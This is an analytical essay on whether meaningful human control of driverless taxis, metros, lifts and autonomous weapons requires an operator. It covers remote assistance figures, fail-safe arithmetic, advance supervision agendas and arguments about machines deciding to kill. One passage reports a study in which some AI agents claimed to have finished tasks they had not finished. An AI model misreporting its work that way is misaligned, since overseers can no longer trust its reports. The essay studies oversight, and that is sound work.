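A driver in the Cruise taxi would probably have seen the woman go under the car, and would be very unlikely to have pulled over with her there. According to premise 5 of the argument for substitution, meaningful human control doesn't require anyone to be involved while the taxi drives, as long as the taxi tracks society's reasons and somebody at the company understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

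People reject premise 5 for different reasons. Some think that rules can't anticipate every situation, so a person should decide shortly before the machine acts. Others expect machines to break down and want somebody who can stop them. Still others think a machine must never make certain decisions, above all the decision to kill, even if it would make them well. None of these reasons requires a person on the spot, since someone far away can decide or press a stop button if the connection is good enough.

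Each worry has a different force for a lift, a driverless metro, a taxi and a weapon.

| Machine | What it may meet | Who can step in while it runs | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Passengers, in a closed shaft | Passengers, who can press an alarm | They wait for help |
| Driverless metro | Passengers and, now and then, a person on the track | Staff in a control room | The line stops, perhaps with a train in a tunnel |
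| Driverless taxi | Anything on a public street | A remote assistant, if the car asks | Often little, but it may block an ambulance |
| Autonomous weapon | Civilians, and enemies trying to deceive it | Depends on the weapon and the connection | It spares the target, but may expose soldiers who rely on it |

Control-room staff who supervise particular trains count as operators, so a driverless metro may still have one. An ordinary lift doesn't.

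### Deciding shortly before the machine acts

The philosopher Peter Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell have both written against autonomous weapons. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, they insist that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to begin each individual attack. The case for such a requirement runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an attack is right depends on facts that nobody can list in advance.
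2. Rules written in advance cover only the facts that their authors thought of.
3. A machine that follows such rules will get some cases wrong that a person who knew the facts would get right.
4. So a person should decide once the facts are known.

The open texture of rules is also a problem for weapons. Suppose a commander's weapon must hold fire if it detects children, but it detects young men who may be carrying explosives or groceries. A sensor may also be unable to tell a civilian from one who seems to have joined the fighting, although the difference may decide whether an attack is lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed in 2018 that robots could not make such distinctions on a battlefield. They concluded that a robot allowed to begin attacks there without supervision would not be under meaningful human control.

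But they don't think the remedy must always be an operator. They discuss Roorda's proposal that commanders can keep control by following a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before launching a weapon. A commander would use the weapon only where it will behave as she intends, and would be to blame if she used it anywhere else. For example, she might release a weapon that attacks only warships, in waters with no civilian vessels, for one hour. Fewer unlisted facts can arise there, so less is left to decide at the last minute.

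Deciding earlier is harder, though. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon. She would need to

- compare its range, accuracy and explosive power with those of weapons that people operate, given the civilians who may be nearby;
- judge whether it can obey the laws of war in that particular place;
- ask whether the mission may call for closer supervision;
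- make sure that her staff could deactivate it immediately;
- consider whether the enemy could tamper with its software; and
- know how well its human monitors, if it has any, are trained.

Someone who decides the day before has to predict some of these things, which they could observe if they decided at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject Roorda's assumption that existing military procedures are enough.

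An operator's presence also does not guarantee that she exercises judgment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that she may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter most morally. She may also have too little information or too few options, be unable to react properly under pressure, or not know what the system can do. If she has two seconds to approve a target on a blurred screen, she makes a near-time decision but can hardly consider it.

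Some mistakes are also hard to see when each decision is reviewed separately. In the example from Baum and colleagues, the research head's software agent turns students away, each time for a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. The pattern becomes visible only after a week of refusals, so if the head had reviewed them one at a time, she might have approved them all. Similarly, an observer might find nothing wrong with any single time a taxi passes a cyclist, even if a thousand such passes made the street unpleasant to cycle on.

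There is almost no reason to demand human judgment close to the moment a lift acts, because engineers can list nearly everything that happens in a closed shaft. There is only slightly more reason to demand it for a metro, since tunnels, fences and platform doors keep out most surprises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars, which would similarly reduce surprises on the road.

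A driverless taxi on an ordinary street meets surprises every day, but they seldom call for a quick decision by a person. The taxi can wait for someone to look if a van blocks the lane, but there is no time to ask anyone if a child runs out. The German ethics commission of 2017 thought that a choice between one life and another depends too much on the actual situation to be standardised, a worry similar to Asaro's. But a remote assistant could not make that choice in half a second either. For taxis, the argument supports having someone the car can consult, rather than someone who approves its manoeuvres.

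For weapons, the objection is strong in a town, where many facts matter and they change by the minute, and much weaker in an empty stretch of sea.

### Stopping a machine that has gone wrong

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini see several roles for human control over weapons. One is to keep somebody accountable, which the tracing condition addresses. Another is to act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction doesn't lead to an attack on civilians.

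The argument for a human fail-safe is that people and machines make different mistakes. A driverless taxi that mistakes a wheelchair for a parked bicycle has misread the evidence that should have warned it, so it has no reason to slow down or request help. A person looking at the same street would probably see a woman in a wheelchair. Aviation already uses people in this way. Pilots normally defer to a plane's collision-avoidance system, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that pilots may override it, for instance when the other plane's pilot is obviously ignoring his own system.

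A supervisor can also make things worse. Let p be the chance that the machine makes a dangerous mistake on a trip, and q the chance that the supervisor fails to correct it. Let e be the chance that she causes a dangerous mistake on a trip that the machine would have completed safely. Without her, the risk per trip is p. With her, it is

pq + (1 − p)e.

She therefore makes the machine safer only if

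(1 − p)e < p(1 − q).

Suppose the machine makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 10,000 and the supervisor catches half of these mistakes. She improves safety as long as she causes a dangerous mistake herself on fewer than about one in 20,000 of the other trips. If engineers then make the machine ten times safer, she has less to do, pays less attention, and catches only a fifth of the mistakes that remain. She now improves safety only if she causes a mistake on fewer than about one trip in 500,000. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is hard to supervise a very safe machine usefully.

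There is reason to expect q to rise as machines improve. Baum and colleagues describe monitoring as the hardest part of supervision for people to keep doing well, because their attention drifts and they get used to odd behaviour. When the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, its safety driver was in the driving seat and could have braked, but federal investigators found she had been looking at her phone.

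In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it because a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer.

Organisations can also put a person in the loop without giving her any real power. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews selected research on drone swarms used in disaster response and describes how an organisation's oversight rules become prompts on an operator's screen. The operator keeps formal responsibility but may lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. If something goes wrong, people tend to blame her because she was nearest, which makes her what researchers call a "moral crumple zone". Longo ran no experiment and did not measure how common this problem is.

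A fail-safe doesn't have to be a person, however. If a lift descends too fast, a mechanical brake grips its rails without anyone having to decide, and more reliably than an attendant could. Metro lines also use automatic equipment to brake a train that goes too fast or passes a stop signal. For lifts and trains, the fail-safe argument supports independent safety equipment and a way to call for help, but not an operator.

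Such equipment works because engineers know which failure to look for and can measure it. Speed is easy to measure, but no simple test shows whether a taxi has misunderstood a school bus or a weapon has mistaken a wedding party for a military convoy. The argument for a human fail-safe is therefore stronger when a machine's possible failures are harder to specify.

The value of having a person present also depends on whether they would have time to act. In the Cruise crash, the taxi had already stopped, and a person only needed to keep it there. A weapon that intercepts missiles may leave no time to act, while a drone that circles for an hour before attacking leaves plenty. Even then, an enemy may jam the connection, so a stop button is of little use unless the drone also abandons its attack when it loses contact.

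### Supervising before and after

Baum and colleagues think people can do much of their supervising before a machine acts and after it has finished. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. A software agent may handle dozens of messages an hour. If its owner checks every action, she might as well do the work herself, and if she checks only overall patterns, she may notice harm too late. Baum and colleagues would therefore shift most of her effort to planning, teaching and learning.

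Before the agent starts, its owner writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. A taxi company could write one too, although Baum and colleagues don't discuss taxis at length:

| Content | For the research head's agent | For a driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine mail and arrange meetings | Take passengers where they ask to go |
| Limits on what it may do | Don't share confidential work | Drive only on certain roads and in certain weather |
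| Considerations to weigh | Students need time with their supervisor | Cyclists need room |
| Conditions for handing over to a person | An unfamiliar or high-stakes request | A blocked road or an unclear signal |

The owner later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. If she finds that students have been losing out, she can add a priority she had never thought to state.

This partly supports premise 5, because nobody has to watch the system continuously. But Baum and colleagues present advance oversight as a complement to intervention, not a replacement for it. The conditions for handing over are meant to bring a person in, so somebody has to be available to respond. Baum and colleagues would postpone using a system in high-risk settings if it can't follow such an agenda, or if its owner can't inspect what it did or make her revisions take effect promptly.

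The handover conditions also have a weakness that a human fail-safe is supposed to correct. They help when the machine detects that it is in difficulty, but a machine that is confidently wrong won't trigger a handover. An inspector may find the mistake later if they don't rely on the machine's own report. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers probed working AI agents for failures and found that some reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

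Baum and colleagues acknowledge that oversight in advance can also be just for show. A company could keep a file of rules and inspection reports that has no effect on how its machines behave. They think their requirements make this pretence easier to detect, but don't claim to prevent it.

### Whether the taxi's operator has really gone

Driverless taxis already combine rules set in advance with people on call. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and the driverless truck company Aurora, how they use these people. Their replies (including Aurora, 2026) show how far they have removed human operators from their vehicles.

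Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest figures. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles for each assistant, although some vehicles will have been parked or charging. Waymo treats its actual ratio as confidential.

In its letter, Waymo says that the assistants don't monitor cars. When a car sends a request, an available assistant responds, usually within seconds, and then waits for a request from another car. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the assistants as "overseeing" the fleet, which may suggest instead that each of them watches 43 screens.

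The published figures support Waymo on this point. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if the assistants were never idle, they could give each ride an average of at most

11,760 × 3,600 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 106 seconds.

Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, including the miles they drive empty. That is about ten miles per ride, and a person could watch only a small part of those ten miles in 106 seconds.

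The same figures don't show how much the cars depend on help. An average of 106 seconds would be enough for ten questions that each took ten seconds to answer, or the assistants might spend most of the day waiting. Finding out requires knowing how often the cars request help, but *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies refused to disclose this.

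Waymo does say that its cars request help less often per mile than they used to. It also says that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers, and that they sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed. So a high number of requests wouldn't necessarily mean the cars are unsafe. But without knowing how many requests the cars make, outsiders can't tell how close a taxi comes to having an operator.

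The companies were more open about what remote workers may do.

| Company | What a remote worker can do | Can the worker drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path, which the car may refuse | No, but specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, which the car may reject, adjust or delay | No |
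| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | No |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path or destination, and nudge it forwards or backwards | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

Waymo says it has never used its tool for moving a car remotely at 2 mph outside training. Tesla lets a remote worker take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving and everything else has failed, and that worker is an operator while steering the car.

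Remote workers largely satisfy the demand for judgment in unusual situations, since the car can stop and consult one. They are much less useful as a fail-safe, and Waymo says that they are not there to prevent collisions. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those in the Philippines. At 50 km/h, a car travels about three and a half metres in 250 milliseconds, and the worker then needs time to understand the scene and reply. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no study or federal standard on how much delay is safe for remote advice.

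Staff may not be able to stop a mistake just after a collision either. Waymo designed its system to alert them to a suspected crash in about 100 milliseconds, but the car is designed to pull over whether or not they confirm it. Pulling over is normally sensible, but Cruise's taxi tried to do it with a woman underneath, so safety depends heavily on whether the car can recognise when it should stay still.

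All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office cites the school bus incident as a reason for doubt, and asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or had a slow connection. But the assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain the error. The error probably occurred because some bad advice is much harder for a car to reject. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it can't so easily reject a wrong answer to a question that it sent to the assistant because its software couldn't settle it with confidence.

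A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed another limit. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street, some at junctions, until the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm this. So many cars sent requests at once that some had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

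A fleet can therefore manage with few assistants on a normal day and still need many more in an emergency. If 700 cars sent a request at the same moment, each of the 70 assistants on duty in February 2026 would have had ten to answer. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more of them or offer fewer taxis. That should help when requests rise gradually, but it helps less when half a city loses power in a few minutes.

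An ordinary Waymo trip has no operator, because nobody is directing or watching the car. Waymo still keeps people on call for its fleet, though, and taxis that could run for years without calling anyone remain hypothetical. Today's driverless taxis support the claim that nobody needs to supervise each trip, but they can't show that a taxi service could do without people on call.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill

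Some people object to any machine deciding to kill, so better sensors and faster connections would not satisfy them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list this among the main objections to autonomous weapons and name the Holy See among those who hold it. On this view, it is wrong to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is and even if it follows the law perfectly.

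One argument for this view is that anyone who kills, even lawfully, ought to recognise that she is ending somebody's life, consider the reasons against it, and be able to refuse. A machine can calculate whether a target meets a legal description, but it can't recognise what a death means or take responsibility for the decision. So when it kills someone, nobody has considered whether that particular person should die.

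An appeal to responsibility only partly answers this objection, which is about how the victim dies as well as who answers for the death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can say that humans may remain responsible for a decision they hand to a machine, since their theory doesn't tie responsibility to a power that only humans have. A commander could then answer for every death her weapon causes.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the commander made the decision when she launched the weapon. She may have chosen only a description, such as armed men near a certain bridge, without considering any individual. But a gunner who shells a distant position doesn't know who is there either. If killing by description is always wrong, so is much of ordinary warfare. Some opponents of autonomous weapons would accept that. Others could answer that the gunner at least chose this position at this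 moment, while a weapon that searches for hours determines the time and place of the attack itself. That answer returns to Asaro and O'Connell's concern about how much a person must know when she decides.

Requiring a human decision may also lead to more deaths. Suppose an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers do in the same conditions. Anyone who still insisted on a human decision would have to justify it to the families of the additional victims. This case is hypothetical for now, because no weapon has shown such a record in a town. But the objection is supposed to hold however good the machine is, so those who make it have to answer this case.

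A human's presence also isn't enough to satisfy the objection. A soldier who approves one target after another without thinking about them gives the victims no more consideration than a machine would, so the objection applies to his strikes as well.

The objection has no force against a lift or a metro. Either may kill somebody in an accident, but neither is given a decision about whom to kill. A driverless taxi comes closer, because its software might steer towards one person and away from another in an unavoidable crash. *Human-controllable AI* says that humans should make the final decision about high-risk operations such as the use of autonomous weapons, but that society should agree beforehand on a car's priorities in a crash. The chapter offers little argument for this distinction, but one reason for it is that an attack on a person succeeds when the weapon hits him, while any death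 a taxi causes is a failure at its task.

Someone who accepts the objection must therefore reject premise 5 for weapons that kill, but can still accept the premise for taxis and for some military machines, such as one that only jams an enemy's radar.

### What governments have asked for

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In early meetings, many said that humans must keep control. According to an overview by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Denmark wanted all use of force to remain under meaningful human control, and Colombia called for international rules to ensure it. The International Committee of the Red Cross saw broad agreement that humans should control a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets.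 By November 2015, nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

Much of this agreement was about the word "control" and left open whether a person must be involved when the weapon is used. Denmark's statement, for example, would require an operator for each attack if "meaningful human control" means what Article 36 meant by it in 2013. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, a commander who understood the weapon and set its limits beforehand might be enough.

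The United States avoided the word "control" because American officials thought it could suggest a weapon that depends on constant human input. A 2012 Defense Department directive, which Firlej and Taeihagh examine in their study of American policy, instead requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. At the international talks, an American delegation argued that people can also put their judgment into effect through automation. Under this position, a person's judgment must shape the use of force, but an operator need not approve each attack. By 2025, drafts in the talks called for human judgment and control suited to the context, which leaves open whether an operator must approve each attack.

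A requirement for human involvement would also have to specify which of the weapon's functions it covers. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish moving, navigating, choosing a target and firing. They describe a South Korean sentry gun, the Samsung SGR-1, that finds targets on its own but needs a person to fire it. A guided missile may instead steer itself to a target that a person has chosen.

The American government took a different approach to cars. Firlej and Taeihagh report that federal guidelines from 2018 dropped the assumption that an automated vehicle needs a human driver, although some states still required a safety driver. But even the weapons directive doesn't rely entirely on decisions made in advance. A weapon that can't complete an attack as its operator intended should either break off or request further instructions from a human, and a request works only if someone is available to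 answer it.
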